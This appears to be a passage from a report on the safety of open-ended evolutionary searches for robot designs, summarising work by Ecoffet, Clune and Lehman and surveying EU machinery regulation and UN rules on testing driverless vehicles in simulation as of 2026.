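Ofria knew what he wanted to prevent, but a search that keeps producing new kinds of design may also produce new dangers. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argue that such searches involve a tension between creativity and control, because the designer influences the results only indirectly.

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish the designer's aim, the incentives written into the search, and the goals the resulting agents pursue. In an ordinary search for a fast robot, the aim and the written incentive are close. An open-ended search may instead reward novelty or survival, in the hope that useful designs emerge as a by-product. Agents that can learn may then develop goals of their own. Biological evolution, for instance, selected for reproduction, but it gave people desires that they can now satisfy without reproducing,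 by using birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues do not consider this kind of divergence purely bad, because they think it produced much of what people value.

Their evidence on whether people can steer such a process is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia damaged the ecosystem without solving the problem they were meant to solve.

Ecoffet and colleagues expect many of the near-term risks to come from designs that fail unexpectedly when they move from simulation to the real world. Testing for this is unusually hard in an open-ended search because people may have to build many interacting robots, as well as obstacle courses that evolve too. As an easier substitute, they suggest evolving designs in a crude simulator and testing them in a more accurate one, though they acknowledge that even the second simulator does not fully represent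 the real world. Ligot and Birattari's later results support using a second simulator in this way, as long as the search never selects designs for their success in it.

Another of their research problems, selective discovery, is to find good designs without ever trying a catastrophic one. They propose a simple benchmark in which a search must find as many different behaviours as possible without testing any that causes a crash into a wall. In a simulator, a crash does no damage. When evolution runs in hardware, a dangerous design can cause an accident the first time it is tried, so a safety test after the search would come too late.

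The paper reports no experiments and, by its own account, makes few confident recommendations. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) develops the argument further, pointing out that constraints suited to an earlier stage of a search may stop working later. For example, a rule that limits how hard a robot's feet may strike the ground offers little protection once the search has produced robots that fly.

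### The rules in December 2026

European law already has a category for some machines that change. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive, as the Northern Ireland Assembly notes. Its list of high-risk products includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, and machinery with such systems built in to ensure safety. Nemko Digital's *EU Machinery Regulation* explains that manufacturers cannot certify these products themselves and must have an independent body assess them.

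The Regulation does not define "self-evolving" in technical terms, as Cristal Standards (2025) points out. In *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*, the certification company Intertek interprets the term broadly enough to include some models that finished training before sale but adapt their behaviour in use. Whether a robot falls into the high-risk category also depends on what handles its safety functions. A robot that rearranged its own legs might fall outside the category if a fixed, conventional device handled all the safety functions, even though each new body could fail in new ways.

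The rules on AI in machinery are still changing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), already in force, amended both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the new regulation moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act to avoid overlapping rules, leaving machinery law to regulate AI inside machines. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write the detailed AI requirements, according to Eurogip's *Community news* (2026). The Machinery Regulation will apply for up to a year and a half before those requirements are due.

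Rules for automated vehicles deal more directly with how far to trust a simulator. A United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules include draft UN Regulation No. 185, which is not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object, and the draft becomes a regulation unless more than a fifth of them do.

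UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers will have to show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a parallel set of global rules requires virtual, track and real-world testing, a documented safety case and monitoring after the vehicles go on sale. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a proposed amendment of June 2026 that would make manufacturers record each simulation tool's scope and limits.

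Regulators are also discussing whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in other vehicle rules. At a workshop that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, participants had not yet agreed how to define levels of credibility, how much uncertainty to allow, or what safety margin to add for it.
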